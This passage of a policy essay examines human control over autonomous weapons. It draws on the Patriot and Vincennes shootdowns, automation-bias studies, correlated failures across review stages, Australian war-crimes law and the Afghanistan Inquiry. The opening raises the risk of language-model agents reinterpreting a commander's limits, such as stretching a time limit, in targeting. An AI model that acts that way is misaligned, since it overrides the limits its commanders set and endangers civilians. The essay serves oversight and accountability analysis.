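Davidovic's evidence about current use is thin, as she partly concedes. She knows of no public evidence that Lattice, the American company Anduril's system for combining battlefield data, is built around a language model, and she says it is unclear how far militaries have taken such uses. Her stronger reasons come from plans, such as the US defence department's January 2026 strategy, which calls for agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Her minimum is also vague,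 because a commander's goal will nearly always explain something about a strike.

She regards a ban on these agents as unrealistic and recommends, among other things, that some of the controlling software should not be open to interpretation by a language model. For Australia, the obvious candidates are the search area, the time limit, the match threshold and the conditions for aborting. An agent could then plan a route within the commander's limits, but it could not reinterpret a two-hour limit as three hours.

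Davidovic thinks that having a person approve the final target may not solve the problem. She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signs the papers, but she makes the mistake mainly because of what the officer chose to show her.

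## Does a human decision at the moment of engagement protect people?

Australia gives up little by exercising so much of its control before the moment of engagement if the people who approve attacks are usually in the position of Davidovic's prosecutor, but a great deal if they often catch mistakes that no engineer, lawyer or planner could have foreseen.

A proper test would count the wrongful attacks that people stop at the last moment, the wrongful attacks they let through and the justified shots they refuse. Refusals matter because someone who refused every shot would prevent all wrongful attacks but leave a port undefended against rockets. Official inquiries cannot provide these counts, since governments usually open them only after a disaster, but they can establish what a crew saw, how long it had and whether somebody could have prevented the error earlier. Two well-documented cases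 come from air defence, where crews have very little time.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked on the system for more than 35 years as a US Army psychologist, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

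On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the air force's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado had begun to descend, and its flight path fitted the computer's criteria for such a missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had.

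Before the launch, the battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. It got no answer because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so this check added hardly anything to the reasoning behind the wrong symbol. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the air traffic.

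According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counts from a later point. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could have held fire while the Tornado's path changed, and the board found that the computer would probably then have reclassified the aircraft. But Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no fault with the crew because they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

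Most of the failures occurred long before the moment of engagement. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that the system tended to misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at following other air traffic.

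After the Tornado was shot down, commanders added a human check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But a ready launcher fires in automatic mode, so the step meant as a human check set off the launch. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which, according to Hawley, it had found while searching for the nonexistent missile.

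The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement adds little confirmation if the same false track misled all of them. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley calls that judgment hindsight.

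The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, noted that real targets were scarce. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two aircraft the Patriots shot down represent about one loss per 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the system's eleven engagements. Civilian traffic in a munition's search area similarly raises the proportion of its engagements that are against wrong targets.

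The board recommended giving operators more control, but this can weaken a defence against missiles. The Patriots had engaged every ballistic missile that threatened a defended area, and none of those missiles did any damage. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force required its own approval for each Patriot shot. No more ballistic missiles arrived, but Hawley says the requirement effectively took the system out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission.

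### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) opens with an endorsement in which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry. He wrote that the ship's Aegis air defence system had collected accurate data, and that nobody had ever claimed it could identify a type of aircraft, so the crew had to do that.

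The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and sent a civilian IFF signal. An operator on the Vincennes also picked up a military signal, most likely from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that a sailor checked the flight schedule in a dark control room and missed the flight. It had left 27 minutes late, and a change of time zone added to the confusion. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the crew kept it labelled as an F-14.

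Captain William Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship heeled over in a hard turn to bring another to bear. He had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft. His crew sent ten radio warnings and got no reply, but they sent none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was talking for much of the flight. Then somebody reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report.

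Crowe could not account for the report. Cox explains that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet, which was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, the answer he received correctly described the jet rather than the airliner.

Crowe doubted that the altitude had settled the matter anyway. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers had every right to suspect it until somebody proved otherwise. He meant this as a defence of the captain. It also implies that the final decision could save the airliner only if proof of its innocence arrived within five minutes. (Crowe had some reason to be generous. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists the points on which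 the inquiry contradicted his own first statements, including his claim that the plane was diving.)

Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides had also heard the aircraft labelled an F-14, but he concluded that it was an airliner. It did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it, as a fighter should have. He also detected no fighter's radar and saw the aircraft climbing steadily. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture, and he did not pass on his view. While the investigation was under way, defence officials were still stressing the superiority of the cruiser's radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

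Earlier decisions had made the mistake more likely. The large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe wanted the Navy to look into adding that. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the situation just before firing. The head of the Navy had objected to sending an Aegis cruiser into such confined waters, and Rogers had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

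### Experiments on automation bias

Carlson and the Patriot crews may have shown automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for this bias in a military setting with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Australia. The samples were representative of the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

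Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose distinguishing features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

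Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice, but that figure probably understates how readily they gave way. If half the advice was wrong, it would have contradicted them in about half the rounds. If they changed their answers only when contradicted, they gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Other effects were small. Harder rounds raised the chance by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points.

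Switching is sometimes reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Those who got all five right switched on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got all five wrong. Among people who did poorly in practice, about half of the switches that mattered were corrections if they knew little about AI, and nearly 70 per cent if they knew a lot. Participants switched most often when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst, so some of the switching is ordinary deference to an expert.

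The study therefore suggests that people often give way to advice they cannot check, and that skill at the task makes them less likely to. It is weaker evidence about soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute, because fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice. But Patriot operators were trained for months to trust one particular machine, whereas the study's participants read a sentence about an algorithm. The experiment also cannot show how an officer would respond to a current AI system that gives fluent reasons for its recommendation.

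### Strikes that people stopped

People sometimes stop an attack. In 1999 NATO planners suspended their strikes on a convoy in Yugoslavia, but this was only a partial success because NATO had already attacked it several times. According to NATO's own briefing, a pilot also steered a bomb away from a church. Both cases involved facts that no engineer or lawyer could have supplied beforehand. Critics of Australia's approach have this kind of protection in mind.

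Carlson's judgment about Flight 655 should be considered alongside them, although it saved nobody. He had the same label for the aircraft as the Vincennes did, and correctly rejected it using a simple test and his own ship's radar. His ship was under less pressure because the airliner was not heading for it.

It is often unclear whether restraint prevented a wrongful strike. The day before the airliner was shot down, the cruiser USS Halsey warned two Iranian aircraft by radio, and they turned away. The crews may have meant to attack and lost their nerve, or they may have been on a harmless patrol and been saved by the captain's patience. Nobody opens an inquiry into a case like this, because no aircraft was destroyed and nobody was killed.

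The Patriot's history illustrates the imbalance. Hawley mentions reports of "close calls" in the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's automatic mode misclassified friendly aircraft. The reports remained anecdotal, and the Army came home with more confidence in the system than before. The two losses of 2003 led to a British board of inquiry, American military investigations, a Defense Science Board task force and a study by the Army's research laboratory.

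The Patriot and Vincennes inquiries are good evidence of how human decisions at the moment of engagement fail but poor evidence of how often they fail, because investigators study the wrongful attacks that people didn't stop. If machines recommended 100 wrongful attacks and people stopped 70, the investigators' reports would cover 30 failures and no successes. They would cover the same 30 failures if machines had recommended only 30 wrongful attacks and people had stopped none. The few known successes can't establish a rate either. Australia could begin to collect the missing figures in its after-action evaluations by recording every refusal and later checking, where possible, what the target was.

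### Time, separate information and the power to refuse

The table compares the three shootdowns with the convoy on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Attack | Time to decide | Information from a separate source | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Almost none | The Patriot crew could wait, but their training discouraged it |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very little | Doubtful, as three posts agreed on a false track | The director could leave the launchers on standby but did not realise what the order would do |
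| Flight 655, 1988 | Under five minutes | The Sides had it but did not send it | Full |
| Convoy, 1999 | More than twenty minutes for the check | A slower aircraft went to look | Full |

Time helps only if a person can use it to learn something. Rogers had far longer than a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile, but he received his worst information in the last half minute. NATO's planners used their twenty minutes to send another aircraft.

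The new information also has to come from a source that would not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose a munition proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong. A supervisor with a separate camera rejects eight of the wrong targets and, by mistake, five of the right ones. Two of the remaining 87 strikes are wrong, or about 2 per cent. A supervisor who sees only the munition's own symbol could also refuse thirteen targets, but she would be choosing more or less at random. On average, nearly nine of her 87 strikes would be wrong, or 10 per cent, the same rate as if she had approved everything. The US delegation in Geneva was right that pressing a button adds little judgment in her case, but a separate camera would give her a basis for judging the targets.

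To be able to refuse an engagement, an operator needs formal authority, controls that do what she expects, and training that treats refusal as a normal result. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, and the tactical director in the second case could have left the launchers on standby. The US Army has since taught Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley still thinks the training is too short, and he doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. In a later test of improved Patriot software, he and his colleagues still saw simulated friendly-fire losses far too often.

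When a crew has only seconds to respond, as with a ballistic missile, requiring someone to approve each shot may lead to deaths without preventing many mistakes. Tighter classification criteria and safe routes for friendly aircraft would probably protect people better. A munition that searches farmland for eighty minutes is different, because nothing about the target forces the operator to decide in the last few seconds of the dive. If the munition circled before diving and sent her video, she could look at the shed before it attacked. The commander would need to decide beforehand whether the munition may attack without her approval if an enemy jams the link.

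## Do many stages add up to control, and who answers when they fail?

A supervisor with her own camera may notice a mistake that everyone before her has missed. Australia's nine stages seem to offer several such checks, since engineers, testers, lawyers, instructors and commanders all have a chance to stop a bad weapon or mission. How much protection this gives depends on whether they tend to miss the same mistakes.

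### When layers of checks reduce risk

Suppose four teams examine a munition one after another, and each misses one fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four will miss the same fault in one case in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that all four teams rely on the same assumption, and that in 5 per cent of cases it is wrong and causes every team to miss the fault. Each team still misses one fault in ten, about half the time because of the assumption and half the time for separate reasons. But together they now miss about 5 per cent of faults, or about 500 in 10,000 instead of one.

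The table varies the example. The rates are invented, and each check misses one fault in ten in every row.

| Arrangement | Faults that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| One check | 10% |
| Four independent checks | 0.01% |
| Four checks that all fail together in 0.1% of cases | about 0.11% |
| Four checks that all fail together in 5% of cases | about 5% |
| Nine checks that all fail together in 5% of cases | about 5% |
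| Four checks that all fail together in 5% of cases, plus one that does not rely on their assumption | about 0.5% |

Going from four checks to nine removes almost no misses if they all share the assumption. The extra check in the last row is no better than the others, but it removes nine-tenths of the remaining misses.

Auditing one stage at a time would not reveal whether the teams miss the same faults, because each team's record would be the same either way. To find out, Defence could, for example, plant known faults in a trial system and record which teams find each one.

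Also, only some of the nine stages can catch any given fault. Use parameters limit the damage a fault can do but don't reveal it, and after-action evaluation comes too late to prevent the first bad strike. If a munition mistakes ferries for warships, perhaps only the testers, the legal reviewers and the instructors have a real chance of noticing before an operation. None of those three groups could have known about the families who moved into the packing shed the night before the attack.

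### Assumptions the stages could share

Test data unlike the place of use could cause several stages to fail together. If engineers and testers used the same dry range, the legal reviewers would rely on results from there, the instructors would probably hold their exercises there too, and the commander would plan within the conditions the reviewers set. If the weapon were then used at a wet port, all of them could be wrong for the same reason.

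*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), a report for Defence's research agency, explains why good data is hard to get. Defence's historical data may be incomplete or biased, public datasets may lack what a military needs, and datasets that Defence builds itself are likely to be small. Users of a finished product often cannot see how its data was collected or processed. A flaw in the data can therefore pass through the later stages even if nobody was careless.

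People at several stages might also assume that:

- civilian vehicles in the next war will look like those in the database
- the contractor's account of how the software works is complete
- the munitions in the store run the version that the testers approved
- somebody at a later stage will correct any mistake

The US Army made the last assumption when it left Patriot operators to compensate for a known fault.

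Automation may also remove some independent checks. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used a prototype command system to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Gaetjens and colleagues estimate that a single vehicle usually needs about four people, so the prototype could replace 68. Some of those 68 people would have noticed things that the others missed.

### Someone else's problem

Sanders sees a related danger that dividing responsibility among many stages may make accountability so diffuse that nobody clearly answers for a failure. She wants Australia to spell out the responsibilities at each stage, so that people do not assume legal compliance is "someone else's problem". She adds that the same criticism arguably applies to every modern military process built this way.

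A tester might report the scores and leave the lawyers to decide whether they are good enough. The lawyers might then approve the munition on the understanding that commanders will use it cautiously, while the commander assumes that nobody would have issued it to her if it were dangerous. Each of them is being fairly reasonable, but no one has asked whether this munition is safe enough for this mission. Diffusion of responsibility can therefore cause a bad strike as well as make it hard to assign blame afterwards, because people at every stage can assume that somebody else has checked.

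### From the designer to the operator

Suppose the legal reviewers approved the anti-ship munition, which confuses ferries with warships, for open water but not for harbours. A commander then orders a search that includes a harbour, and an operator activates the munition. It hits a ferry and kills thirty passengers.

Australia's war crimes law is mainly in Division 268 of the Criminal Code, which punishes individuals. It is an offence to direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An honest mistake is usually not a crime, but recklessness is enough for some elements of an offence. A person is reckless if she is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification.

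The engineer who designed the recogniser would be hard to convict of a war crime. He did not direct an attack, and to convict him of aiding a war crime, a prosecutor would generally have to prove that somebody else committed it and that the engineer meant to help. If he hid the problem with ferries, he might face some other charge, or his company might face a claim for breach of contract. Much the same applies to a tester who never included a ferry in the trials. The legal reviewer did the job properly in this case by writing the harbour restriction.

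The commander's criminal liability depends on what she knew. If she had read the restriction, knew that ferries were running and ordered the search anyway, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. If nobody had passed the restriction on to her, she may have committed no crime. The operator is probably less likely to be convicted than she is, unless he knew about the ferries. For war crimes, the Code allows a defence of superior orders if the accused was legally obliged to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, provided it was not manifestly unlawful.

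Command responsibility extends criminal liability to people who did not commit the crime themselves. Hare, in *Australia/Afghanistan, Inquiry into the Conduct of Australian Defence Forces*, sets out the provision, section 268.115 of the Code. A military commander is criminally responsible for war crimes by forces under her effective command and control if two conditions are met:

- She knew that they were committing or about to commit such crimes, or was reckless about it.
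- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

Additional Protocol I seems slightly wider, because it also covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach. But both rules require a breach by a person under the commander, and a munition cannot commit one. Command responsibility could apply to a commander who ignored an operator's habit of launching into harbours, but not to one whose munition hit the wrong target without anyone intending it.

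Everyone involved with the ferry might therefore have fallen slightly short of what was expected of them without committing a crime. Defence could still reprimand people or remove them from their posts. Or it might find no fault with them, as US Central Command did with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Australia itself could still be responsible. In a war between states, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. No court has to convict anyone first. If the munition reached the harbour because five offices each failed to pass on a warning, Australia could not escape responsibility by showing that each failure was small. But compensation requires a violation, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, and the government might argue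 that the strike was a reasonable mistake. The passengers' families might also struggle to find a court that would hear their claims.

### Duties with names attached

A defender of Australia's system can reply that relying on one operator's final decision is no better, because it may concentrate the blame on someone who had little control. Gaetjens and colleagues warn that operators and commanders could become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for what an automated system did. A possible example is the Patriot officer whom an Army board recommended for a reprimand after the loss of the F/A-18.

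Stages can give each person a duty they are able to perform. In the ferry case, the testers would have to include civilian ships in their trials, the reviewers to write down any restriction, a named official to pass it on, and the commander to confirm that she had read it. An investigator could then find where the warning was lost. If the only control were an approval button, the investigator might learn only that the operator had pressed it.

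Military aviation is a working example, and Mark McCallum recommended it as a model in a 2019 article for The Forge. Engineers follow standards for designing, building and maintaining an aircraft, while the operational side recruits, trains and regularly tests the crew. McCallum argues that senior leaders can accept personal liability for events in which they took no direct part only because they trust this kind of governance.

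McCallum also found a gap in responsibility between engineers and instructors, because a machine-learning system is both built and trained. He thought Defence would need entirely new functions and authorities to design and approve the data for training, testing and validating such systems. Several later stages depend on that data, so a mistaken assumption in it could undermine them all, and there might be nobody responsible for it. The Accountable Officer, whom Defence introduced in 2026, could take on this task if the officer has the expertise to question the contractor's data.

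Officials' duties also have to differ from one another, as well as being clear. If five officials sign the same statement that a munition is safe, each may sign because the other four have.

### Defence's own case study

Gaetjens and colleagues examined an imagined command system in which one person manages many uncrewed vehicles. They based it on the research prototype from the 2018 exercise, Allied IMPACT, which Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had built together. The system could carry out some tasks by itself and recommend others for approval. One module would take the operator through nine steps before she could release a weapon.

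They concluded that Defence needed an accountability framework to establish when operators and commanders answer for decisions made by or with AI. An officer who receives a recommendation from her staff can normally rely on a chain of people to have assessed it, even if she doesn't know the details. When the recommendation comes from software, there may be no such chain. Gaetjens and colleagues therefore ask how much she must know about how the software produced the recommendation before she can fairly be held accountable for approving it.

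The screen can make this harder. A future version might monitor the operator's voice and eyes for signs of overload and show her less information when it detects them. This could help her concentrate, but it might also hide a report she needs. The system could also limit her to a list of preset "plays", or standard tasks. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether she would be accountable for a poor result if she had thought of a better plan that the system did not offer.

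Many low-risk decisions, made one after another, could add up to a high risk. A small chance of misidentifying one truck grows when the search area contains ten. Similarly, if each of 100 independent decisions has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of serious harm occurring at least once is about 9.5 per cent. One possible control is to require a person's authorisation after the system has made a certain number of decisions by itself.

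Gaetjens and colleagues consider two ways of allocating responsibility but do not choose between them. Defence could share it among everyone whose work contributed to a decision, including designers. That would encourage engineers to think about ethical risks early, but might make them the new crumple zones. Alternatively, the operator could take on a commander's responsibilities and answer for everything the system does, including decisions she had no part in. This fits the military hierarchy better, though she would need suitable training and perhaps a higher rank.

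The study was modest, with one full-time worker for about three months and an imaginary system. Devitt had also helped to write the method it applied. The team did not have time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, so the gap it found may already have been partly filled. Defence has since created the Accountable Officer, but its 2026 policy does not settle what a commander must know before it is fair to blame her for a strike.

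### What the Afghanistan Inquiry found about reporting

The ADF's record in Afghanistan is a test of how well layered oversight works in practice. In 2016 the Chief of Army asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), an independent statutory investigator, to look into rumours of war crimes by special forces. The allegations concerned what soldiers had done to people, most of whom were already prisoners, and did not involve autonomous weapons.

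The IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), by Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve major general, found credible information that Australian personnel had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two more. It identified 25 current or former personnel as perpetrators, either principals or accessories. None of the incidents was a disputable decision in the heat of battle. But "credible information" is not a finding of guilt, and Brereton compared it to reasonable grounds for a supposition. He examined 28 other incidents in detail and found the suspicions unsubstantiated.

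The ADF had four layers of oversight: operational reports, quick assessments, military police investigations and inquiries by appointed officers. All of them failed to detect the killings. One important reason was that they relied heavily on what the patrols told them. Troop commanders usually watched from a distance and could not see inside the compounds. Staff officers routinely embellished their reports with standard wording to make even lawful engagements plainly appear to follow the rules of engagement. Some reports were outright fabrications, though the staff who wrote them did not always know it. Legal officers contributed, typically by explaining what a report had to include. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the Inquiry also found that members of the task group had submitted false operational reports and deliberately misrepresented operations.

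Some soldiers carried weapons or radios to place beside the bodies of people they had killed, so that photographs would match the false written report. In one case, military police had more than thirty photographs showing a dead man close to a weapon. Neither they nor an inquiry officer found any reason to suspect a breach of the law. The IGADF inquiry later received new information and reopened the case, but the public version of its report withholds the details.

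This resembles the shared failure in the calculation. The ADF had a separate source of information, complaints from local Afghans, but its officers tended to presume that the complaints were insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. Officers who did quick assessments generally looked for evidence to refute a complaint, so additional officers would probably have reached the same answer.

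Brereton placed responsibility overwhelmingly on patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. He found no evidence that more senior commanders knew of the crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them, but he thought that troop, squadron and task group commanders bore moral responsibility for what happened under their command. He also found that commanders had contributed indirectly by embellishing reports and not challenging patrols' accounts. In a statement published by the Australian Department of Defence (2020), the Chief of the Defence Force accepted that higher command should have recognised sooner that the special forces units could not sustain all the demands on them. The findings also show a limit of command responsibility in criminal law, since a false report that keeps a commander ignorant may also protect her from liability.

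The comparison with autonomous weapons is limited because the Afghan cases were deliberate killings that people worked to conceal, and a munition has no motive to conceal what it does. Its recorded images might give investigators evidence besides the patrol's own account. Brereton thought official helmet cameras might do more than any other single measure to assure the lawful use of force, and a soldier's private camera had already exposed at least one apparent war crime. But people decide what a munition records, who receives the recording and how to describe it. A unit that wanted to avoid questions could accurately report the ferry as "a vessel matching the target profile".

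The evidence is also old, since it concerns operations between 2005 and 2016, and the Inquiry made 143 recommendations for change. Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents, so the ADF did eventually investigate itself seriously. But the earliest of the alleged killings dated from 2009, seven years before the Inquiry began, and a software fault in an autonomous weapon could recur many times in that period.

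The commander of Joint Task Force 633, the national headquarters for the deployment, told the Inquiry that when he wanted to find out how a detainee had died, he could bring in the military police only by alleging a possible illegal killing. He asked for powers like a coroner's, so that a deployed commander could find out what had happened without first having to suspect someone of a crime. His evidence is especially relevant to a strike like the one on the ferry, because after a mistake by an autonomous weapon there may be no suspect at all. Engineers and operators will probably also speak more freely to an investigator who isn't looking for one.

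Where there was credible information that Australians had unlawfully killed an identifiable Afghan, the Inquiry recommended that Australia compensate the family without waiting to establish criminal liability. Australia could do the same for the families of people killed by an autonomous weapon's mistake, while investigators work out which stage failed.
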